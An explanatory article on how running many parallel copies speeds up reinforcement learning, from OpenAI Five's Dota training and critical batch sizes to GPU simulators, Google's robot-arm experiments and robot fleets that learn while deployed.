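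In June 2018 OpenAI reported that the program played 180 years of Dota a day on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gave a figure of 900 years, counting each of the five heroes separately. According to OpenAI, the program had played about 45,000 years by the match against OG, an average of 250 years a day over the 180 days on which it was training, spread across ten months. That is about 91,000 times normal speed. Since each game ran at roughly half speed, this implies some 180,000 games at once.

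*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that both pooled experience and averaged gradients. The machines running the games sent their records to as many as 1,536 GPUs. Each GPU computed a gradient from 1,920 time steps, and all the GPUs applied the average gradient. At full size, one update used 2.9 million time steps, or about four and a half days of play. The system learned with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

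Computing the updates took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day. This accounted for only about 30 per cent of the spending. About 60 per cent went on generating experience to learn from, split evenly between the GPUs that chose the heroes' actions and the processors that ran the games. The rest went on overheads.

Much of that experience was useful for only a few minutes. In the early months, the game machines sent in whole games, which can take two hours to play. By the time the learner used them, the policy had changed thousands of times, and the resulting gradients were often "useless or destructive". In the final system, each machine sent about half a minute of play roughly once a minute. When Berner and colleagues deliberately delayed the data, a lag of about eight versions of the parameters, a few minutes in a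 run of many months, slowed learning significantly.

Reusing old data also can't make up for a shortage of new data. When the learner used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long. With an eighth of the usual game machines, each piece was used about six times, and the agent never got as good as a simple hand-written program. But using slightly old data was better than waiting for perfectly fresh data. When the games and the learner waited for each other, the agent needed about as many updates as in the normal version but took nearly three times as long to reach the same skill.

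To measure the gain from more copies, Berner and colleagues increased the batch eightfold, from 123,000 time steps to 983,000, and used eight times as many machines. The agent reached a given skill about 2.5 times sooner, which is 0.31 of the eightfold speedup that perfect scaling would give. The run used more than three times as much experience in total.

### The exchange rate between updates and experience

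McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give a formula for this loss:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a given performance, and E is the total experience used. Smin is the fewest updates that could reach that performance with unlimited experience per update, and Emin is the least experience that could reach it with unlimited updates. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin.

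The formula follows from how noise affects a single update. When the gradient is noisy, the learner must take smaller steps. McCandlish and colleagues calculate that an update from a batch of size B achieves 1/(1 + C/B) of the improvement that an exact gradient would, where C is the critical batch size. The number of updates needed is then Smin × (1 + C/B), and multiplying by B gives the total experience, Emin × (1 + B/C). As a fraction of the minimum, the excess is C/B for updates and B/C for experience, so the product of the two is always 1.

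| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Experience, as a multiple of the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of experience. Using ten times as many copies cuts the updates to 1.1 times the minimum, which makes training at most 1.8 times as fast but takes five and a half times as much experience. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining updates by 8 per cent.

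The critical size is roughly the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the square of the true gradient, so researchers can estimate it without trying many batch sizes. In the earlier example, with a true gradient of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, it is nine machines, which achieve half the possible improvement per update. A hundred machines achieve 92 per cent. As a policy gets better, the true gradient tends to shrink relative to the noise, so larger teams become useful later in training. Difficult tasks with long delays between action and reward are noisier, so they can also use larger batches. McCandlish and colleagues give useful batch sizes ranging from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions of time steps for Dota.

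They concede that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", but in tests on eight tasks the formula predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. For the eightfold Dota experiment, it gives a critical size of about 270,000 time steps. The larger batch was 3.7 times that, so even unlimited experience per update would have saved only a further 21 per cent of the updates. This estimate is probably too low for the run as a whole. The experiment covered only early training, the gain was increasing with skill, and Berner and colleagues didn't retune the learning rate for the larger batch, which may have made it less effective.

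### Thousands of robots on one chip

Many simulated robots can now run on a single GPU, whereas OpenAI needed a data centre to run its games. Older simulators calculated the physics on ordinary processors and ran the neural network on a GPU, so they had to copy data between the two at every step. Newer ones do both on the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), this has cut training on sets of robot tasks from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on one GPU.

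*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made the approach popular. Thousands of simulated robots practised walking at the same time on a curriculum of tasks, and within minutes this produced a policy that also worked on a real robot. The paper reports that training time fell by several orders of magnitude compared with earlier work. The short runs also sped up the research itself, because the researchers could do many of them to find out which parts of their set-up they could remove.

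A GPU speeds up simulation by running many copies at once, not by making each trial faster. *ReForge* (2026) measures this in a simulator for programs that choose the picture quality of streamed video. One step takes the GPU about 3.4 milliseconds whether it is running one copy or 65,536. A single copy runs about 600 times slower than on one core of an ordinary processor, and the GPU needs about a thousand copies to match that core. With 262,144 copies, it is nearly 12 times as fast as the whole 24-core processor.

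Recent simulators show similar gains in total output, up to a limit that depends on the task. *Octax* (2025), a set of simple arcade games, reached 350,000 steps a second with 8,192 copies of Pong before the GPU ran out of memory, while a processor-based system levelled off at around 25,000 steps a second. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Massively Parallel Simulation for Low-Thrust Multi-Revolution Rendezvous* (2026), which simulates spacecraft meeting in orbit, 10,000 copies on a GPU ran 67 times as fast as a 16-core processor at its best. In *HARL-A* (2025), simulations with four robots per environment stopped getting faster at about 5,000 environments, but those with one robot per environment kept getting faster beyond 10,000. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which simulates surgery, the limit varied by task, and heavy physics such as flowing blood took most of the running time even when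 learning was switched on.

Most of these figures are steps per second, sometimes measured with the simulated agents moving at random and without learning. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) measures learning, in tasks where the agent must earn rewards while keeping something else, such as the number of collisions, under a limit. On a task with a four-legged robot, about 4,000 parallel environments matched the rewards of the standard set-up, and about 8,000 exceeded them in much less time. A few thousand copies can evidently still help with learning, but adding ten thousand more may not.

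### When extra copies do the same thing

*SAPG* (2024) examines training with 24,576 environments, about a hundred times as many as PPO's developers used. Ordinary PPO failed to scale to this number on robot manipulation tasks. The critical batch size explains part of this, but the samples are also too similar, because all the copies follow one policy and the randomness in their actions causes only small departures from it.

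The tossing machine's throws, for example, average 4.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2. If 24,576 copies throw once each, only one or two throws will differ from the average by more than 0.8 metres per second. If a much better technique needed a speed of 6 metres per second, which is nine standard deviations above the average, the chance of any one throw reaching it would be about one in ten billion billion. No realistic number of copies would find it. Adding more randomness to every copy's throws would help the search but spoil the throws that already work.

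*SAPG* ("split and aggregate policy gradients") divides the environments among a leader policy and several follower policies. Each follower learns from the experience in its own group of environments. The leader learns from its own group's experience and the followers', using weights like those in IMPALA to correct for the differences between its policy and theirs. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policies share one network, with an extra input identifying the policy, and that a bonus for random behaviour encourages them to stay different.

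The followers have to explore away from the leader, but not too far, because variety makes sharing somewhat less efficient. If a follower's throws average 4.6 metres per second and the leader's average 4.2, with the same spread, a throw at 4.6 gets a weight of about 0.14 in the leader's update. If the follower's throws average 6 instead, a throw at 6 gets a weight of less than one in a hundred million billion, so the leader learns practically nothing from it. The leader could reach 6 only through followers in between, or by copying the successful follower's policy outright.

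Agents with different policies can also share experience without a leader. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) studied several agents in the same environment, each with its own policy, in tasks where rewards are rare. Each agent combined gradients from its own experience with gradients from the others' experience. The agents learned in fewer steps and earned higher rewards than agents trained with several competing methods. On some harder tasks, agents that didn't share experience never learned. This agrees with the earlier calculation about rare successes.

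Some kinds of variety have to come from the environment instead. Dota contains a powerful creature called Roshan that heroes can kill for a reward. Beginners always lose to it, so the agents learned to stay away and would never have discovered that they had become strong enough to win. Running more copies of the same game would only have reinforced this avoidance. Berner and colleagues set Roshan's health at random in each training game, between zero and its full value, so that even weak agents sometimes won. They also varied the heroes' starting strength and equipment, and each of these changes had to be thought of and programmed by a person.

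### Seven million updates

By 5 April 2019, eight days before the match against OG, OpenAI Five had gone through 220,076 versions of its parameters, with 32 updates per version, or about seven million updates. Berner and colleagues report one update every two seconds. At that rate, seven million updates would take 163 days, close to the 180 days of actual training. Each update started from the parameters produced by the previous one, so the run had a minimum duration, as in the slot machine case, and the critical batch size limits how far additional copies could have shortened it. Simulated robots learn to walk in minutes both because walking needs far fewer successive updates and because thousands of robots practise at once.

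OpenAI's last big improvement to the program came from a longer training run. An earlier version lost both its games at a tournament in August 2018. OpenAI was already using most of the project's computers for training, so it could add more compute only by training for longer. The later version, trained with eight times as much compute, beat the August version in 99.9 per cent of games.

Training speed also only partly determined how long the project took, because many of its ten months went on working out what to train. OpenAI's engineers changed the game version, the network or the agent's inputs about every two weeks. They developed methods, which they called surgery, for carrying the old parameters over into the changed system. Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after each of 20 major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40, though they acknowledge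 that they would have made fewer changes in practice. Afterwards they trained a new agent from scratch with the finished design. The training took two months and about a fifth of the original computing, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the one that had beaten the champions.

OpenAI warned that gathering this much experience can be impractical outside a simulator. A thousand real machines practising nonstop would need 45 years to match the experience OpenAI Five gathered in 180 days.

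## Google's robot arms: learning that has to happen in the real world

A simulator can give a robot thousands of hours of practice in an afternoon, but the practice is useful only if the simulated world behaves like the real one. It usually does for walking. The walking policy that simulated robots learned in minutes also worked on a real robot, and simulation has been effective for drones and for robot dogs that do backflips. Picking up objects and folding them are much harder to simulate, so in 2016 Google had groups of real robot arms practise together and share what they learned.

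### Where simulators go wrong

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, a 2025 editorial in Science Robotics, the roboticist Ken Goldberg traces the difficulty to the contact between gripper and object. The points of contact keep changing, materials bend by tiny amounts, and friction depends on microscopic roughness that is extremely hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulation can therefore look realistic and still train a robot to use a grip that fails on a real glass.

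Soft materials make this worse, because a towel can fold in many ways and each fold changes where the next contact will be. People are also a problem, because no equation predicts how someone will react when a robot reaches past them. Walking is easier, probably because the robot touches the ground at only a few points and can correct a slight slip with its next step.

Roboticists disagree about how much real-world data robots need. According to The Robot Report, a trade news site, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect an approach like the one behind chatbots to produce humanoid robots that can do surgery, factory work or housework within a few years. Goldberg expects a much longer wait, because chatbots learned from a huge stock of existing text and nothing comparable exists for robots. He accepts that training on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he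 and the optimists mainly disagree about when. The timing depends partly on how fast a group of robots can gather experience.

### How long real practice takes

For real robots, the time needed to gather experience is

T = E / (N × u × r)

where E is the experience the robots need, N is the number of robots, u is the share of the time that each robot is in use, and r is the experience it gathers per hour of use. For ten tossing machines making 360 throws an hour each, T is 3,600 / (10 × 1 × 360) = 1 hour, and it doubles if they stand idle half the time.

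For a real arm, r depends on its motors, gravity and how fast it can safely move. To speed up learning, its owners can only buy more robots, run them for longer, or find a way to learn from less experience.

The formula gives an optimistic estimate. It assumes that the learner keeps up with the incoming data and that an attempt by the hundredth robot is as useful as one by the first. It also leaves out the minimum time that successive rounds of learning require.

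### Fourteen arms and 800,000 grasps

*How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) explains that Google connected its robots because a robot that learned only from its own experience could take far too long to acquire a useful range of skills. Google had already tried shared learning on a large scale with grasping. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between 6 and 14 arms at a time tried to pick household and office objects out of bins, making about 800,000 attempts in two months.

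Each arm had a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. A neural network used the camera image to estimate the chance that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the program generated 64 random candidates, kept the six with the best estimates, generated 64 more that resembled those six, and repeated the last two steps once. It did this several times a second, so an arm could adjust if an object rolled away.

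The arms began with random movements, which succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of attempts. The researchers retrained the network four times on all the data collected so far, and by the end around 70 per cent of attempts succeeded. In tests on unfamiliar objects, the policy failed on 10 per cent of its first ten grasps from a full bin, compared with 32.5 per cent for a hand-designed system.

Levine and colleagues also trained the network on only the earlier part of the data. The failure rate on the first ten grasps was 52.5 per cent with the first eighth of the attempts, 30 per cent with the first quarter and 25 per cent with the first half. The improvement may not be due only to the amount of data, because the later attempts were also better, made by a more skilful policy with more movements per attempt. Each figure also comes from only 40 grasps. Over 120 grasps, the failure rate was 25 per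 cent with half the data and 17.5 per cent with all of it, a difference small enough to be partly luck.

The experiment did not include a test with only one arm. Each arm averaged between 39 and 91 attempts an hour, counting nights and idle time, depending on how many were running. At those rates, one arm would have needed 12 to 28 months to make 800,000 attempts. Since the network changed only four times, successive rounds of learning took up little of the two months, and twice as many arms could probably have done the work in about half the time.

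### Two experiments with doors

In October 2016 Google researchers published two experiments in which robot arms learned to open doors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) compared one robot with several on the same task. Hardly any other work with real robots from this period made that comparison.

They used a form of Q-learning. In a table, the program can find the best action by looking for the largest entry, but an arm can move in infinitely many ways. Gu and colleagues therefore restricted the network's estimates to a simple shape. For one joint, the estimated value of action a is

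Q = V − ½ × P × (a − m)²

where the network computes V, P and m from the current situation and P is positive. The formula describes a hill with its top at m, so the best action is always m and the program needn't search for it.

As in IMPALA, the arms pooled their experience in one learner, which kept updating the network without waiting for them. Two arms learned to pull a door open in 2.5 hours, with no human demonstrations, and the final policy succeeded 20 times in a row. One arm needed "significantly more than 4 hours". Two arms therefore learned more than 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as fast as one, a parallel efficiency above 0.8.

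This is good evidence that a second robot helps, though the task was fairly easy. The door stayed in the same place, and the reward depended on how far the arms were from the handle and how far the door had moved. Twenty successes in a row are also less conclusive than they sound, since a policy that works 86 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving them.

In a simpler task, reaching for a random point, two and four arms both learned much faster than one, but four did little better than two. The single arm also ended up with a worse policy. Each arm produced 20 steps of experience a second while the learner made about 100 updates, so with one arm the learner made five updates for every new step. Gu and colleagues think that such a shortage of new data can slow learning and harm the final policy. Part of the gain from a second arm may therefore come from reducing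 the number of updates per new step, which slowing the learner would also have done. With four arms there was almost one new step per update, and the learner may have become the bottleneck. In simulation, too, more data stopped speeding up learning beyond a certain point, and Gu and colleagues suggest that a faster learner would raise that point.

*Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search* (Yahya, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the other experiment, which was about learning a more general skill. Each of four arms had its own door, and a person first guided each arm through the movement by hand. Each arm then improved a simple controller that only had to work for its own door, while a shared neural network learned from camera images to imitate all the controllers. The training also kept the controllers close to what the shared network could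 reproduce.

Training this network could take hours, during which the arms would normally have stood idle. Yahya and colleagues let them keep practising while the network learned from earlier attempts. This raises u in the formula but introduces some staleness. In simulations with up to eight arms, the change made training substantially faster and required only modestly more attempts in total.

The two groups shared different things because of message size. Gu's arms used no camera, and a step of experience was little more than 21 numbers, so it was easy to send. Yahya's arms recorded images, so each arm's computer kept its recordings and sent parameter updates instead.

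The shared policy opened an unfamiliar door in most of the positions tried, with 50 attempts per arm. A policy from one arm trained on one door couldn't open the unfamiliar door at all. This doesn't show that four robots learn better than one, because the single arm had practised on only one door. If it had practised on all four doors in turn, it might have learned the same general skill, but more slowly. Yahya and colleagues don't report the hours of practice or the number of practice attempts for the real arms, so the real-world speed-up can't be calculated.

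### QT-Opt and the value of fresh attempts

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) returned to grasping with seven arms and a form of Q-learning that can use old data. Much like the 2016 grasping system, it chose movements by repeated sampling, but it estimated the value of a whole series of movements. The arms therefore learned to knock over a ketchup bottle before picking it up, or to separate objects that were too close together.

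The arms made about 580,000 attempts over four months. Because they stored every attempt, each new experiment could reuse the data from the previous ones. Success rates on unfamiliar objects were as follows:

| Training data | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| First 320,000 stored attempts | 78% |
| All 580,000 stored attempts | 87% |
| 580,000 stored attempts plus 28,000 by the latest policy | 96% |

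The last 260,000 stored attempts raised the success rate by nine percentage points, and just 28,000 fresh attempts by the latest policy raised it by the same amount. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that fresh attempts are more valuable because they expose the policy's current mistakes. If the policy wrongly predicts that a grip will work, an arm tries it and fails. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the network continued training during the fresh attempts, but the difference is too large to ignore. It also means that E depends on which attempts the robots make.

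A test in simulation showed the same thing. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one policy on 300,000 steps from a simple hand-written program, which lowered the gripper at random places and closed it, and another on 300,000 steps from a half-trained policy. The program and the half-trained policy each succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. The two policies trained on their data succeeded in 20 and 37 per cent of attempts, but a policy trained on 150,000 steps from each source succeeded in 86 per cent. The hand-written program almost always moved the gripper down and then up, so its data contained little about what happens after other movements.

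The arms were in use for about 800 robot-hours, or 4 per cent of the four months, so u is 0.04 and r is 725 attempts per hour. That is one attempt every five seconds, which is surprisingly fast, since an attempt could include up to 20 movements and ended with a check for success. If all seven arms ran for 800 hours each, r would be about 104 and u about 0.27. Either way, u × r is 28 attempts per robot per hour of calendar time. At that rate, a single arm would have needed 28 months to make the same number of attempts. No real-world experiment tested how well one arm would have learned.

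### When a person controls every robot

The grasping arms could practise alone at night. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) instead used imitation learning to train mobile robots to follow over 700 different instructions in office kitchens, such as opening a drawer or standing a bottle upright. People demonstrated about 130,000 episodes with 13 robots over 17 months, or roughly 590 episodes per robot per month (19 a day). A QT-Opt arm made 35 times as many attempts a month, but many of them failed, while every human demonstration succeeded.

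The resulting policy carried out 97 per cent of the instructions it had practised and 76 per cent of new ones, which were mostly new combinations of familiar actions and objects. In new kitchens or with different counter surfaces, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time.

| Experiment | Robots | Duration | Attempts | Main result | One-robot comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levine and colleagues, grasping | 6–14 | 2 months | About 800,000 | 10% failures on first ten grasps | None |
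| Gu and colleagues, one door | 2 | 2.5 hours | Not reported | 20 successes out of 20 | Yes, well over 4 hours |
| Yahya and colleagues, several doors | 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Opened an unfamiliar door in most positions | For generality only, with one door |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, grasping | 7 | 4 months | About 608,000 | 96% success | None |
| Brohan and colleagues, kitchen tasks | 13 | 17 months | About 130,000 demonstrations | 97% on practised instructions | None |

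Only Gu and colleagues measured how much sooner a group of real robots learned a skill than one robot did, and they used two robots for an afternoon. The larger experiments show that robots can learn from pooled experience, and the formula gives the calendar time the group saved in gathering it. The speedup in learning a given skill could differ from the speedup in gathering experience, as it did for OpenAI Five, where eight times as many machines made learning only 2.5 times as fast.

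### What each extra robot costs

Grasping suits unattended practice because the task more or less resets itself. The arm drops the object back into the bin and scores the attempt by comparing photographs of the bin taken before and after the drop. People still had to swap the objects to keep the data varied. In the QT-Opt experiment, they did this every four hours during business hours and left the arms with the same objects at night and at weekends. Most tasks need more human help, such as refolding a towel, refilling a glass or mopping up water.

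If a person must spend s seconds resetting each attempt, k people allow at most k/s attempts per second, however many robots there are. At ten seconds per reset, one person would have needed about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, for QT-Opt's 580,000 attempts, even with a thousand arms. Relying on human demonstrations limits data collection even more, because each robot needs a person for as long as it is gathering data.

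Robots also become less alike as they work. Levine and colleagues found that the fingers of their grippers wore down unevenly over the months, and the cameras sat at slightly different angles from the start. The same command then has slightly different results on different arms, so experience from one is a little misleading for another. When Yahya and colleagues moved one arm's camera by 4 or 5 centimetres, their policy opened the unfamiliar door in only 52 to 54 per cent of attempts.

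But these differences are also useful. A policy trained with 14 cameras at different angles can't rely on one exact angle, and Levine and colleagues credit this variety with making their system work without calibration. Making all the arms identical might speed up learning but produce a policy that fails on an arm that differs from them.

Scoring errors are another problem, because nobody can watch every attempt. Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 recorded failures of their best policy and found that three were successful grasps that had been scored wrongly from the photographs. The policy learned well despite such errors, but with thousands of robots doing many kinds of tasks, it would be hard even to notice which scores were wrong.

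### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg argues in his editorial that an enormous amount of data is still missing. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that large vision-language models learn from, according to a calculation he credits to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. The largest dataset of robot demonstrations reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. Goldberg writes that a general-purpose robot will therefore take 100,000 years at current rates of collection.

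The first step is about right. Ten trillion words is a realistic amount of text for a recent language model, and a person would need 76,000 years to read them at 250 words a minute without sleep.

The second step is much weaker, because it assumes that robots need as many years of data as language models used. A year of reading and a year of folding towels contain different amounts of information, and nobody has shown that they can be treated as equal. People learn to handle objects in a few years of childhood, though they start with brains and hands that evolved for it. The figure is best read as a measure of how much more text and image data exists than robot data, and the amount robots need could be very different.

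The step from data to calendar time also assumes that robots will always collect one year of data per year. With more of them, the formula gives very different answers:

| Robots | Share of time in use | Years to gather 100,000 robot-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 |

The 4 per cent in the third row is the lower of the two estimates for QT-Opt, and the row shows that buying robots achieves little if they mostly stand idle. But keeping 10,000 robots in use half the time would be expensive. If people controlled them all, as in the RT-1 project, each robot would need operators for 84 hours a week. At 40 hours per operator, the fleet would need 21,000 full-time operators for 20 years.

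### Ways to need less robot data

Goldberg objects to the suggestion that robots can learn from videos of people, because a flat picture doesn't show exactly how fingers and objects move in three dimensions. He estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry, but he doesn't expect computers to be able to recover those movements from it in the foreseeable future. Video also contains no motor commands and doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing.

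That objection applies to learning precise movements, but pictures can teach a robot other things it needs to know. RT-1's network was trained on ordinary photographs before any robot data, and it did better than a version trained from scratch. It also took its representation of the instructions from a separate model trained on text. A robot that starts with this knowledge doesn't need to learn from its own experience what an apple looks like or what "drawer" means. So a large part of what can be learned from those 100,000 years of text and images may not have to come from robots.

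Simulation can also fill some of the gap, even for handling objects. Brohan and colleagues added simulated episodes with objects that their real robots had never encountered. In tests of the real robots on these objects, success rose from 23 to 87 per cent for actions practised in simulation, and from 7 to 33 per cent for instructions that combined the objects with other actions. Performance on the original objects fell by only two percentage points. (Recordings of grasps by QT-Opt's differently built arms also helped.) But the robots already had thousands of real demonstrations of picking up and moving things. They mainly had to learn from simulation how to recognise and approach new objects, so the result doesn't refute Goldberg's point about contact and friction.

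Hans Peter Brøndmo, writing for Everyday Robots, the Alphabet company that built the RT-1 robots, makes a stronger claim for simulation. He says that in 2016, robots needed the equivalent of four months of one robot's time to learn a simple grasp that succeeded 75 per cent of the time. With simulation, he says, a single robot later learned to open doors 90 per cent of the time after less than a day of real-world learning. This is a company's account of its own progress, and it compares different tasks and learning methods, so the whole difference can't be attributed to simulation.

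Better learning methods also reduce E, and the evidence for this is clearer. Kalashnikov and colleagues compared QT-Opt with the 2016 grasping method in the same simulator. With the older method, 60 robots reached a success rate of 55 per cent, 280 reached 71 per cent and 1,000 reached 85 per cent. QT-Opt reached 88 per cent with 30 robots, so it did better than the older method did with 33 times as many. If progress like this cut the 100,000 robot-years to 1,000, then 10,000 robots in use half the time would collect that much experience in about ten weeks.

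Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots that already earn money. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose parcel-sorting machines have gathered 22 years of data in four years. Engineers make such robots reliable enough to sell by combining learned skills with older methods based on geometry and physics. Customers pay for the robots' time, and remote operators help when a robot gets stuck. In a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, Goldberg was still arguing that data is scarce (Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*).

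Robots' commercial work funds their practice, but it doesn't always give them varied experience. A welding robot that repeats the same movement all day adds almost nothing new after the first hour, and a parcel sorter handles many different parcels but no other kinds of object, such as towels. Goldberg proposes expanding from one skill to a related one, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. How far this can go depends on whether robots keep improving while they work. Companies with fleets in service had begun to test this by 2026.

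## Robot fleets that learn while they work

Three studies tested whether a fleet of robots can keep improving a shared policy while using it. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained up to ten robots at once, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained 16, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 96. All the robots had two arms and came from AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer that also took part in the research. They practised everyday jobs such as stocking shelves, making tea and packing phones, and people put everything back after each attempt.

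### How a fleet shares what it learns

Each robot runs the current policy and records what its cameras see and how its arms move. When an episode ends, the robot uploads the record to a central store. A learner in a data centre keeps drawing batches from the store, updates the policy and sends the new parameters to every robot. IMPALA divided the work between actors and a learner in the same way for games. In the systems built by Pan's and Wang's groups, a robot switches to a new policy only between episodes, so that each record comes from a single policy.

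The whole loop takes minutes. In a 16-robot run by Wang and colleagues, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach the robots. Within an hour, one robot's mistake can therefore start to change how the other 15 behave. In Google's 2016 grasping experiment, the researchers retrained the network only four times in two months.

Yu and colleagues ran the policy itself in the data centre. Their robots sent it camera images and received movement commands, so they needed a good connection at all times. Recordings made up most of the traffic. The recording of one phone-packing episode takes up 1.58 gigabytes, and the 96 robots finished about 24 episodes a minute, so the fleet produced roughly 5 gigabits of recordings a second. The site's link could carry 30 gigabits a second, so recordings alone would have filled it if the fleet had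 been about six times as large.

### Starting from a model that already knows what a phone is

Each of these fleets began with an already trained *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "Pack the phone", and outputs movements. Developers train such a model on images and text from the internet, which teach it to recognise objects and follow instructions, and on recordings of robots at work. The three groups used Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 models and trained them further on demonstrations of their own tasks.

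These models plan movement in short stretches called *action chunks*. For Yu's robots, a chunk lasts one second and contains 30 steps. Each step has 16 numbers, seven for the joints of each arm and one for each gripper.

A model trained this way can attempt many tasks, but long tasks require it to be extremely reliable. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, or about 150 chunks. If each chunk has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, the robot completes 0.999¹⁵⁰ of its attempts, or 86 per cent. To complete 98 per cent, it needs a chance of about 99.99 per cent on each chunk. More demonstrations do little to close this gap, because people seldom make the same mistakes as the policy and so seldom show how to recover from them. Practice with the current policy puts the robot in the situations it needs to learn to recover from, as it did for QT-Opt.

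Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) learned from its own attempts as well as from people. Its training method, RECAP, estimates the chance of success at each moment of an attempt. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 during a chunk of the attempt, that chunk has an advantage of 0.1. RECAP labels the chunks with the highest advantages as good, along with any corrections made by a person. It then trains the policy on both good and bad chunks, with the label as an extra input, and the robot later runs with the label set to "good".

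Wang and colleagues say this approach greatly improves performance on individual tasks but adapts slowly. The robots get a new policy only after they have gathered a batch of attempts and the learner has trained on all of it. Until then, every robot keeps making mistakes that could be avoided using the data already collected.

### How much time extra robots save

Pan and colleagues built a system, SOP (scalable online post-training), that runs existing methods continuously instead of in batches. They tried it with RECAP and with *HG-DAgger*, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and then hands back control. The policy learns to imitate the corrections. HG-DAgger worked better. After three hours of practice by ten robots, a single policy succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at restocking groceries, 96 per cent at folding laundry and 98 per cent at assembling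 cardboard boxes.

They then measured how long one, two and four robots took to reach 80 per cent success on the grocery tasks. The first and last columns of figures are theirs, and the rest follows from them:

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency | Total robot-minutes | Success after 3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 173.6 | 1 | 1 | 174 | 80.5% |
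| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 0.61 | 287 | 92.5% |

Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, an efficiency of about 60 per cent, so Pan and colleagues are generous in calling this scaling near-linear. The four robots used 65 per cent more robot time in total, but they finished more than an hour and a half sooner.

The figures are also rather uncertain. Going from one robot to two made learning 1.4 times as fast, and going from two to four made it a further 1.8 times as fast, although extra robots normally help less and less. Pan and colleagues give only one time per fleet size, so it is hard to tell how much of this is luck. The speed-up also depends on the target chosen. The single robot only just reached 80 per cent before the three hours ran out. It would have missed a target of 85 per cent, and the speed-up from four robots could have been far larger.

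Sharing learning among more robots doesn't remove the need for successive updates, which would explain why four robots achieved no more with 287 robot-minutes than one did with 174. But Pan and colleagues suggest that several robots provide more varied experience, so the policy is less likely to adapt to the quirks of one workstation. This may be why the larger fleets ended up with better policies.

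Another of their experiments compared practice with more demonstrations, starting from a policy trained on half of their roughly 160 hours of demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, whereas three hours of practice with SOP raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. If four robots took part, as in the group's other small experiments, the practice took at most 12 robot-hours, and each robot-hour still raised the success rate, on average, about 40 times as much as an hour of demonstrations. The practice included corrections from people, so it also took human labour.

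Fleets still need the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also started SOP from policies trained on an eighth, half and all of the demonstrations, and the policies trained on more of them performed better at the end. Practice seems to be very effective for fixing a policy that nearly works.

### Working out which second of a four-minute task went wrong

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy a person's corrections, and makes little use of the robot's own failures. Wang and colleagues wanted to learn from everything the robots did. Their 16 robots practised eight tasks, four in grocery restocking and four that take three to five minutes: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. Each episode earns a single reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which arrives after about 200 chunks of actions and doesn't show which of them mattered.

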